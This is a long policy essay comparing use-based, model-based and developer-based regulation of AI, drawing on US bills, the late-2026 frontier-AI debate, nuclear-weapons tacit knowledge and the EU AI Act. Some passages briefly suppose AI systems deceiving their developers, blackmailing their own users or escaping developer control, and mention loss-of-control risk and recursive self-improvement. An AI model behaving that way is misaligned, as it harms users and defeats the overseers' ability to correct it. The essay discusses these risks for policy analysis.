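# Regulating AI by Its Uses: Which Applications Improve Human Life, and Can the Law Tell Them Apart?

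## Regulating the use, the model or the developer

Lawmakers regulating AI have three main targets to choose from. Use-based regulation applies to what people do with an AI system, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans, whichever model the system runs on. Model-based regulation applies to an AI model itself, for example because of its capabilities or the computing power used to train it. Developer-based regulation, usually called "entity-based" in policy papers, applies to the companies that build the most powerful models.

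Many people favor regulating AI by its uses for a practical reason. Capable models are already in public hands, and a government that cannot take the technology back can still decide what people may do with it. To do this well, lawmakers need a test that separates good uses from bad ones and a way to enforce it. They also need evidence about wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, which can differ greatly from how much a company produces. Most proposals settle for a harm test, under which a use is legal unless someone shows that it is dangerous or violates rights. Far fewer propose a benefit test, which also requires a use to do people or society some good.

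### Four stages at which law can act

During training, a company runs large amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output. A law at this stage might require the company to report a large training run or to guard the parameters against theft. At release, the company makes the model available to outsiders, and a law might require safety tests first. At deployment, a business builds the model into a product, such as a hiring tool or a tutoring app. EU law calls the party that supplies an AI system its provider and the party that puts it to use its deployer. Use is what a person does with the product, and much of the relevant law is old, such as the law against fraud, which applies whether or not the fraud involves AI.

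A rule has to reach more people at each stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US firms that build the most advanced systems at five to ten, while a single popular system can have hundreds of millions of users. The stages also overlap, because a developer can use a new model itself before anyone outside the company has seen it, for instance to trade on financial markets or to help build the next model.

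Use-based law often depends on a product's intended purpose, which is the use its supplier declares. US medical device law calls the same idea "intended use". A company that markets an app for relaxation can avoid rules that would apply if it claimed the app treats an anxiety disorder. This approach works tolerably well for a system that only processes insurance claims, but badly for a general-purpose model, because it can do so many tasks that no single use defines it.

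The EU's AI law deals with the difficulty by separating models from systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act treats a model, at its core a set of weights, as one component of a system, which is a specific setup that someone can deploy for particular uses. LawAI calls the distinction "somewhat artificial." Because the act defines a "serious incident" only for systems, it is unclear what the developer of a model must report.

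Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Once it publishes them, it can do neither, and it cannot recall the copies. Regulators then have few options besides regulating the developer's decision to publish or the people who use the copies.

### The case for regulating use

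The best-known version of the use-based argument comes from the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) begins with how governments have treated earlier technologies. No single law regulates how companies build computers, but the law punishes people who use them to commit crimes. Likewise, courts try people who attack others with hammers, but legislators do not create special rules for hammer factories. In the 1990s, lawmakers applied the law to browsers and websites but not to the underlying protocols, such as TCP/IP for networking and SMTP for email.

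Perault also argues that most of the necessary law already exists. Statutes on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices have no exception for AI. Prosecutors may lack technical training, and agencies may need better ways to share information. Where new laws are necessary, Perault wants them to address risks for which there is evidence, with benefits that outweigh their costs and any harm to competition. A separate a16z policy essay calls regulating development "a bank shot" and argues that a government that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters instead of asking every toolmaker to assess whether someone might use the tool to commit fraud.

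Perault also argues that rules on model development would protect incumbents from competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a startup cannot. Perault's firm has an interest here, since it invests in startups that would bear the compliance costs, but the concern is reasonable, and advocates of developer-based rules share it.

The hammer comparison is weaker. Legislators regulate some tools, such as explosives and prescription drugs, before anyone misuses them, so the history of technology law does not settle which kind of tool an AI model is. A hammer also does nothing unless a person swings it. By 2026 a16z had put its position in more conditional terms. In the podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm's lawyers and investors argue for rules on harmful uses until researchers better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning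 the danger it adds to what people could already do. They also argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to go out of date.

In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, which sets out the approach in more detail. It proposes sorting uses into tiers of risk, imposing heavier duties on riskier uses, and enforcing them through choke points such as app stores, payment firms and web hosts. Since an agency could never inspect every user, it can ask an app store to remove a product instead.

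The article also argues from US free-speech law, since American courts have treated software as a form of expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If publishing model weights is also speech, a law that requires a license to publish them could be unconstitutional, while a law against using a model for fraud would not raise that problem. It is uncertain whether the comparison holds, because programmers read source code and exchange ideas in it, and nobody reads a file of several hundred billion numbers that way.

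A preprint from June 2025 contains a more general objection to regulating the model. Regulators normally write a rule to achieve a particular aim, such as fewer road deaths or fair access to credit, but the many uses of a general-purpose model share no single regulatory objective. For example, a model should not invent details when it summarizes a patient's record, but it needs to when it writes a short story, and a standard for the model would have to suit both uses. The objection is persuasive for everyday harms but less so for aims that hold across every use, such as refusing to help anyone build a biological weapon.

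A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that no test before release can certify a system for every context in which it might operate, or predict what it will do with a tool that does not yet exist. It recommends continuous evaluation in the real world, modeled on the rules for drivers and doctors.

### What use rules cost and what they miss

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan challenge the assumption that use rules are the less burdensome option. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that was under serious consideration until March 2025. Legislators had proposed its basic framework in at least a dozen states. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's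 access to services such as banking, insurance, healthcare or education, or to opportunities such as a job.

The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it covered the small choices leading up to a final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a vacancy on social media. Because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, the business might plausibly have to give the state an impact assessment. An employer who asked a chatbot to help draft the job description might have to do the same. The bill exempted many small businesses as users of AI, but the reasoning applies to any larger employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to push decisions about AI up to senior management, which would slow the scattered experiments through which new technologies usually spread.

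Ball had made a version of this point earlier in the Hyperdimensional newsletter post *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, which argues that regulating only by use "may sound more market-friendly" but often produces a far broader regulatory scope. The Texas bill is an example. But some use rules are narrow. A ban on making fake nude images of real people, for instance, imposes no requirements on a company hiring an accountant. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use-based regulation may be justified, and their paper sets aside narrow systems such as facial recognition.

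Their second objection, that some risks do not begin with a use, is harder to answer with better drafting. A model might acquire a tendency to deceive people, or the ability to help with a biological weapon, during training. The businesses and individuals who later use the model will usually be unable to detect or remove such a property. They may even be its victims, and a rule about what users may do does not address an AI system that blackmails its own user. A stolen model is dangerous before it has any customers, and a model that its developer can no longer control may never have a deployer.

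Legislators also have to name the risky uses in advance, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliament that some of the more extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model" and compared pursuing them one use at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole.

In a white paper of March 2023, the British government promised to regulate the uses of AI through the existing regulators in each sector. By February 2024 ministers had acknowledged that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, so there might be no regulator responsible for a risk common to all their uses. The King's Speech of July 2024 promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. Part of the case for one is that it would reduce duplicated work. If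 the same flaw appeared in chatbots used by a bank, a hospital and a school, three regulators would each have to find it, and none of them could order a change to the underlying model.

### Why not the model, and why perhaps the company

A law that regulates models must define which models it covers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill from State Senator Scott Wiener, covered those whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million in computing. Their developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms," defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

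That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that did much better on mathematics and coding largely because it used more computing power "thinking" before it answered. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence that training compute was already a poor measure of danger. Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing that generates artificial training data, or a failed run that the company restarts from a checkpoint. If states decided differently, the same model could be regulated in one state and exempt in another.

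A legislature could define the law's scope by a dangerous property, for example by covering any model that deceives its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would create a perverse incentive, because a company that wanted to stay outside the law would do best not to look for deception. They also point to dangers that have little to do with any one model's features. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret and use it to train its own model. Two models that each seem tolerable could be dangerous together, if one is a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model that has the knowledge.

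Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead. Their sample statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A generalist legislator can understand a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that frontier AI resembles banking, where the law supervises companies because a failure inside a bank can turn a sound product into a risky one overnight. By contrast, the law can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory.

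Regulating the developer also removes some problems of definition. If a model-based law requires safety information to be published with each new model, someone must decide when an altered model counts as new. Under a developer-based law, the company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in any of its systems, whether or not they count as new.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, though courts and banking regulators have long experience with that tactic. The larger weakness is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, many of the firms that matter will fall below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no "very good answer" for those. Their comparison of costs is also a little unfair to use-based law, because they measure a fully drafted Texas bill against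 an outline whose duties could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. A $1 billion threshold would spare startups in any case, but nobody can say how heavy the burden on the covered companies would be until the duties are written.

### One model, four uses

Suppose a large company trains a general-purpose model that handles text and images. A student uses it to draft a history essay. A lonely man finds comfort in a companion chatbot built on the model, which is an AI system that its operator offers for a continuing emotional relationship. An employer buys a tool that uses the model to rank job applications. A teenager uploads a classmate's photograph to an app that also runs on the model and gets back a fake nude image.

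| What the model does | Answerable under use-based rules | Answerable under model-based rules | Answerable under developer-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts homework | The student, under school rules; perhaps the school or the company behind a homework app | The developer, if the law sets a standard for the model's output, such as a detectable watermark | The developer, if it must publish how its models should behave and they behave otherwise |
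| Comforts a lonely user | The operator of the companion chatbot | The developer, if the law requires tests for manipulation before release | The developer, if it finds that its models foster dependence and fails to report it |
| Sorts job applications | The employer, and perhaps the vendor of the hiring tool | The developer, if the law requires tests for bias before release | The developer, if it must disclose known flaws and hides one |
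| Fakes a nude image | The teenager and the company behind the app | The developer, if the law requires safeguards against such images | The developer, if its procedures for preventing abuse fall short of what the law requires |

The entries in the two right-hand columns depend heavily on their "if" conditions. Under SB 1047 as its sponsor wrote it, the developer would have owed nothing for any of these four acts, because none comes close to causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A developer-based law on the Carnegie pattern, which concentrates on frontier risks, would probably not reach them either. Only the use-based column lists someone answerable for what happened to the job applicant or the classmate.

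Use rules also have gaps. If the model tends to encourage lonely people to withdraw from their friends, every companion chatbot that runs on it may do the same. The operators may not know, or may be unable to correct it except by changing supplier, whereas a single fix by the developer would help all their users at once. If the teenager downloads an open-weight model and makes the image on a home computer, there is no app to remove and no payment to block. Under a use rule, the authorities can then pursue only the teenager, after the image exists, and any websites or messaging services that carry it.

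So the three approaches compete less than their advocates sometimes suggest. In all four cases a person is close to the harm, often along with a business, and use-based law can reach both. The case for rules on models and developers rests mainly on harms that have no such person, or that occur before anyone could identify one.

### The dispute in late 2026

Those upstream harms have dominated the American debate this year. By July 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three proposed independent testing and a US-led body but differed on how large a part Washington should play. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly so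 that work on preventing risks could keep up.

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30. It rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five elements for a federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government could block a release or a training run through a defined administrative process. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which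 AI systems improve their own capabilities without human involvement. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Most of this applies before the public has used anything. The plan mixes the legal targets. A frontier model triggers the tests, and the evaluators examine the company. The speed limit also resembles use-based law, since it would restrict one use of a powerful new model, the improvement of its successors. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold, and Hassabis endorsed a call from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for international action.

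David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry is shaping its own regulation to suit itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had already answered the September essay by arguing that product liability should discipline AI companies, without a system of government approval. Under product liability, a company pays when its product injures someone. Like the a16z position, this approach waits for a harm, but it makes the maker pay instead of the user. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. His argument is stronger for catastrophic risks, since a lawsuit after a pandemic would not meaningfully compensate anyone and few companies could pay the damages.

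Other critics want stronger controls and trust the companies less. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, then adds that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter summary, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison of bank supervisors to METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, by arguing that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. That was a fair criticism of the September essay, but the November plan addresses part of it, since it would give the government power to block models and make compliance a legal duty.

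Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's premise that careful companies can make the risks very small, which Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts without argument. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate," and so takes little comfort in a race in which others copy it. The two agree that a federal law on frontier AI should not stop states from going further, but Mowshowitz would give Congress more room to override the states on deepfakes, content labels and child safety. Rules on everyday uses would then be easier to override than rules on frontier models.

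Congress may take this up soon. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, though Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. The executive branch has already tried a kind of model-based regulation, without a statute defining when it applies. In 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable for everyone. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the result as a de facto system for licensing models that the president alone controls. It wants Congress to write clear procedures, including a power to restrict a model temporarily.

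Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much any of this can accomplish at the frontier alone. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They argue that some people who want to slow AI down assume, like the executives they criticize, that sufficiently capable AI will overcome every other obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues doubt this. They report that in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

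Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think a society that relies on keeping models safe or out of the wrong hands has too few defenses. They want more investment in resilience, the capacity of institutions to withstand misuse and accidents. This favors action at deployment and use, but gives little support to simply banning uses of AI. They criticize people who treat existing professions and organizations as fixed and limit AI to protect them. One of their examples is the resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. A ban on such cars would also be use-based regulation, and if that evidence is right, it would cause more road deaths.

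## Nuclear weapons and the claim that a technology cannot be uninvented

The practical case for regulating AI by its uses assumes that governments cannot take the technology back. People have made a similar argument about nuclear weapons for decades, usually by saying "you can't uninvent the bomb." A group of prominent American defense scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished." The writer Jonathan Schell held that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* contrasts his view with the difficulty of relearning a lost skill.

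The claim that a technology cannot be uninvented is hard to dispute if it means only that nobody can erase knowledge once it is public. It does not automatically follow that anyone who wants the technology can have it, or that governments can only manage how people use it, though people often draw both conclusions. An opinion piece in Common Dreams recalls that Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to use such bombs to clear Arctic ice for seaports. The idea survives in libraries, but nobody has acted on it. Useless ideas may well go unused, but several governments consider nuclear weapons very useful. The harder question is whether a country that gave them up and wanted them back could simply follow the old instructions.

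### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, argued that the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons could not all be written down. Their article reappeared as a chapter of MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols." People can store it in a document or a computer file and send it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge has not been put fully into words, and perhaps cannot be. For example, most adults can ride a bicycle, but they teach children by holding the saddle because written instructions would not teach them to ride.

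Science depends on tacit knowledge too. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often could not build one without hiring someone who already had.

Explicit knowledge stored in thousands of libraries will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge exists only in people, so it fades without practice and is lost when they die if they have trained no successors. Anyone who wants to recover it has to learn by trial and error, much as the first practitioners did, and may end up with a slightly different skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore suggest that if every country stopped designing and producing nuclear weapons for about two generations, people might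 lose the ability to build them from the surviving diagrams, and a later government would have to reinvent the weapons.

Whether this applies to nuclear weapons depends on how much of the work requires tacit knowledge. The physicists who planned the first bomb expected that very little of it would. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once someone had produced the material for it. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 12 theoretical physicists, including assistants, and 26 experimental staff. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

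MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American. By the late 1980s designers had programs of up to a million lines, running on some of the world's fastest computers, but they still described their work as an art. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the force of a test explosion. One designer tried to write a classified textbook that would make all of the designers' knowledge explicit, but gave up. A new recruit with the right background in physics took about five years to become useful, and one interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the country.

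These people had a motive to stress their own judgment. The US government was considering a ban on nuclear tests, and many designers opposed it, arguing that judgment comes from testing. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny that judgment mattered, and the laboratories' computer specialists didn't either, though they had the most to gain from claiming that their programs could replace it.

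### How the bomb spread

The Soviet bomb project suggests that building a nuclear weapon takes more than written instructions. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. When the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but the work eventually required many times that number.

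Britain had experienced people as well as information, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They helped write a manual from memory that was supposed to spare their country "all the laborious Los Alamos work," but Britain still took five years to build a bomb. In 1944 planners had imagined that a British atomic research establishment covering both reactors and weapons would have fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

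The delay in both countries may have had little to do with skill, because they also had to produce plutonium, which is slow and expensive. Two other cases help separate the lack of skill from the lack of material. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to the national supply of nuclear material and to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests failed, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterward. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, which accounts for part of the failure. According to news reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. The gift appears to have had little effect on how fast Pakistan developed its own weapon.

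Buying equipment did not solve the problem either. Iraq began its program in the 1970s and bought advanced machinery from companies in several Western countries, but it still had no bomb in 1991. A shortage of skilled people held it back, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its easiest route to plutonium.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge a problem for their argument. Apart from Livermore, every new program they studied seems to have succeeded at its first test. If the necessary skill were extremely rare and local, some of those tests should have failed. The evidence fits a more moderate view, that a determined government can acquire the skill but needs years and a large organization to do it.

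### What "uninvented" can mean

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to push their conclusion too far. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not, and this alone makes the task easier. Some of the tacit knowledge also exists outside weapons programs, for instance in the nuclear power industry. Finally, a group that wanted only a crude weapon might be able to take shortcuts. They write in their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research rules this out.

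So they use "uninvented" in a limited sense. After a long enough break, rebuilding an arsenal would take so much time and effort that inspectors and intelligence agencies might notice before anyone finished. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process but doesn't necessarily stop it. Uninvention in this sense would work only if plutonium and enriched uranium were tightly controlled and governments came to believe that they were safer without the weapons. Dennis, taking an intelligence analyst's point of view, similarly judges that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond.

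Later work on disarmament treats the question as one of degree. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that no process can guarantee that a country will never rearm. But a weapons program needs people to fund it, recruit for it, repair its buildings and persuade politicians that it is worth having. When they stop, the program starts to deteriorate and becomes harder to rebuild.

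The United States let some of its ability to make nuclear weapons lapse and then began to rebuild it. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the country stopped designing, building and testing new warheads and let much of its skilled workforce go. Time reported that the Biden administration was spending $4.6 billion on Los Alamos in one fiscal year, 130 percent more than the laboratory had received five years earlier, as the country prepared to manufacture again. A magazine published by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes mentoring as a way to pass on lessons that no manual or database contains. The laboratory evidently believes that it could lose this knowledge. Still, the United States was able to start again after three decades, though it is a rich country and had kept its existing weapons and many of the people who understood them.

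### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Livermore itself. In 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn later left. None of them had worked on weapons. They could ask for calculations and hypothetical tests, but they had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. The exercise took three years, two more than the laboratory had expected. At the end a senior designer, James Frank, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang," on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

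Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) takes this to mean that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could have designed a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein had doubted it, pointing out in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that censors had removed nearly everything from the official report that would show whether the design worked. The surviving fragments of the laboratory's own critique mention calculations that disagreed with the physicists' numbers, and call confidence in the expected force of the explosion unwarranted. Frank's remark became public only decades later, as Dobson remembered it.

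Documents that the National Security Archive (2025) published last year resolve part of this doubt. Introducing official briefings on the experiment, Frank listed its success among the few facts about it that were not secret, and a State Department notice from the time refers to "a workable nuclear weapons design." The technical evidence is still secret, so outsiders cannot check the laboratory's conclusion. The experiment is also limited in what it can prove about other physicists. Asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

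The three physicists produced only a paper design. Their report assumed that a country would also have factories and a plutonium plant, at an estimated cost of $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. The experiment therefore weakens the idea that designing a first bomb requires training under people who have already made one. It did not test the skills of making the parts and getting them to work together, which occupied most of the staff at Los Alamos, in the Soviet Union and in Britain.

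The physics behind nuclear weapons is in textbooks, but the weapons have not spread widely, which suggests that governments need more than public knowledge to build them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. South Africa also built nuclear weapons and then gave them up. The National Security Archive describes access to plutonium and enriched uranium as still the most significant barrier to building them.

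### Technologies that people delayed or dropped

Nuclear weapons are one of many technologies that spread less than people expected. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, lists many others in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive dust. Treaties ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller's planned bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

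Other cases on the list have little to do with caution. The Soviet Union canceled an early version of the internet, and in the 1990s the American military dropped a ten-year plan to build thinking machines and paid for more practical computing instead. For centuries, people in England built no mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

Maas thinks that a list of abandoned technologies probably understates how often people hold back. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the machines that nobody built. Observers also tend to assume afterward that an abandoned project could never have worked. That is plausible, but the list is also biased in the other direction. It cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out failed attempts to stop a technology. It also mixes deliberate restraint with cases where a technology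 was too expensive, fell victim to office politics or was simply overlooked. And a secret program looks like restraint until someone exposes it. The Soviet Union, for example, went on developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them.

Related research avoids some of these problems by identifying "resisted technological temptations," technologies that existing institutions have held back for a long time even though somebody stood to gain from them. Nuclear power is the main American example. No reactor on which construction began after 1978 produced electricity in the United States until 2023, largely because regulation made new plants uneconomical. Another example is the genetic modification of human embryos, for which a Chinese researcher went to prison. Neither case required a world government or a police state, which some opponents of an AI pause believe a lasting ban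 would need. But most of these pauses have lasted fifty years at most, so they provide little evidence about a permanent one. The nuclear power case also shows that a society can hold back a technology it would have been better off having.

Maas does not think this history makes restraint on AI likely. Technologies were easier to abandon when they needed many years of work before earning any money, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI companies sell every intermediate version of their product, and several of them compete.

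### Copying a model and training a better one

As with nuclear weapons, people can copy some knowledge about AI but not all of it, though they can copy more of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi remark that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it. The weights of an AI model are an extreme case because they are a file, and every copy is exactly as good as the original. Weapons designers, by contrast, had to judge whether two warheads built from the same plans were really the same. A person who downloads an open-weight model needs suitable hardware and some standard software, but not the skills of the team that trained it. Dennis describes a similar change in biology, where a method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and now comes as a machine that any laboratory can buy.

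A published model is harder to take back than a bomb. Each bomb uses up plutonium or enriched uranium, so a government that controls those materials limits the number of weapons even if the plans leak. Another copy of a model costs almost nothing. Controls on computer chips can restrict how many copies run at once and how large they are, but they cannot remove the file from computers that already hold it. People already run open image models at home. Anthropic shut off Fable for everyone, but nobody can do that with a published model.

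Training a stronger model is closer to building a bomb. It takes many scarce chips, a team that has done similar work, and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI (2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, could draw 946 megawatts. A site of that size is difficult to hide. Governments could in principle monitor such sites, much as they monitor uranium enrichment plants. Rules such as the waiting periods in Amodei's pacing plan would apply before the public could copy a new model.

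The comparison has limits. Unlike plutonium, chips are ordinary commercial goods with countless legitimate uses. Developers keep finding ways to get more from less computing power, as OpenAI did with o1-mini, so the size of a data center may become a worse guide to the capabilities of the models it produces. People can also improve a downloaded model by training it further, at a small fraction of the original cost. If AI systems take over more of AI research, some of the skill that expert teams now have will become software that others can copy.

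Still, the difference matters for policy. The claim that it is too late to stop AI is true of the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Governments may still be able to prevent more powerful models, though whether they should try is a separate question.

Developers also keep releasing models that nobody can withdraw. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones, so unless policy or company practice changes, much of what only the leading companies can offer now will soon be available to download. The Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it led the open-weight models on an independent index on December 3.

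The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot tried to make this model less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before release. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but the previous model had scored 33 percent, so the public still received a far more capable hacking tool. Until it published the weights on November 4, the company could have removed more material or kept the weights private. Anyone with a copy can now train the missing material back in.

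## The European Union's list of banned and high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, is the most detailed attempt to regulate AI by its uses. It also covers uses of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. An employer that ranks job applicants with software built on a downloaded Chinese model has the same duties as one that does so with a rented, closed American model, because the duties depend on what the software is used for.

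Most of the act sorts AI systems by what they are for, though it also has rules for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | What the act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell the system for this use or use it this way | February 2025 (December 2026 for fake intimate images) |
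| High | Ranking job applicants, scoring exams, assessing borrowers; safety parts in products such as medical devices | Duties for both provider and deployer | December 2027 (August 2028 for products) |
| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters; video games | No special duties | None |

Businesses must also take some steps to teach their staff about AI, whatever the level of risk. A person who uses AI for private purposes is not a deployer and has no duties under the act.

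### The two lists

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, contains the full wording of the bans. In short, the nine prohibited practices are:

1. manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their decisions and are likely to cause significant harm
2. exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same result
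3. scoring people on their behavior or personality over time, if the score leads to unfair treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
4. predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
5. building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
6. inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
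7. using biometric data, such as faces, to deduce a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality
8. identifying people in public in real time for police purposes, with exceptions
9. making realistic intimate images of a real person without consent, or child sexual abuse material

Most of these bans apply only to a particular purpose, place or effect, so the underlying technology stays legal. For example, police may not predict crime from a personality profile alone, but they may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, therefore tells businesses in *Prohibited practices* that the bans require a case-by-case assessment.

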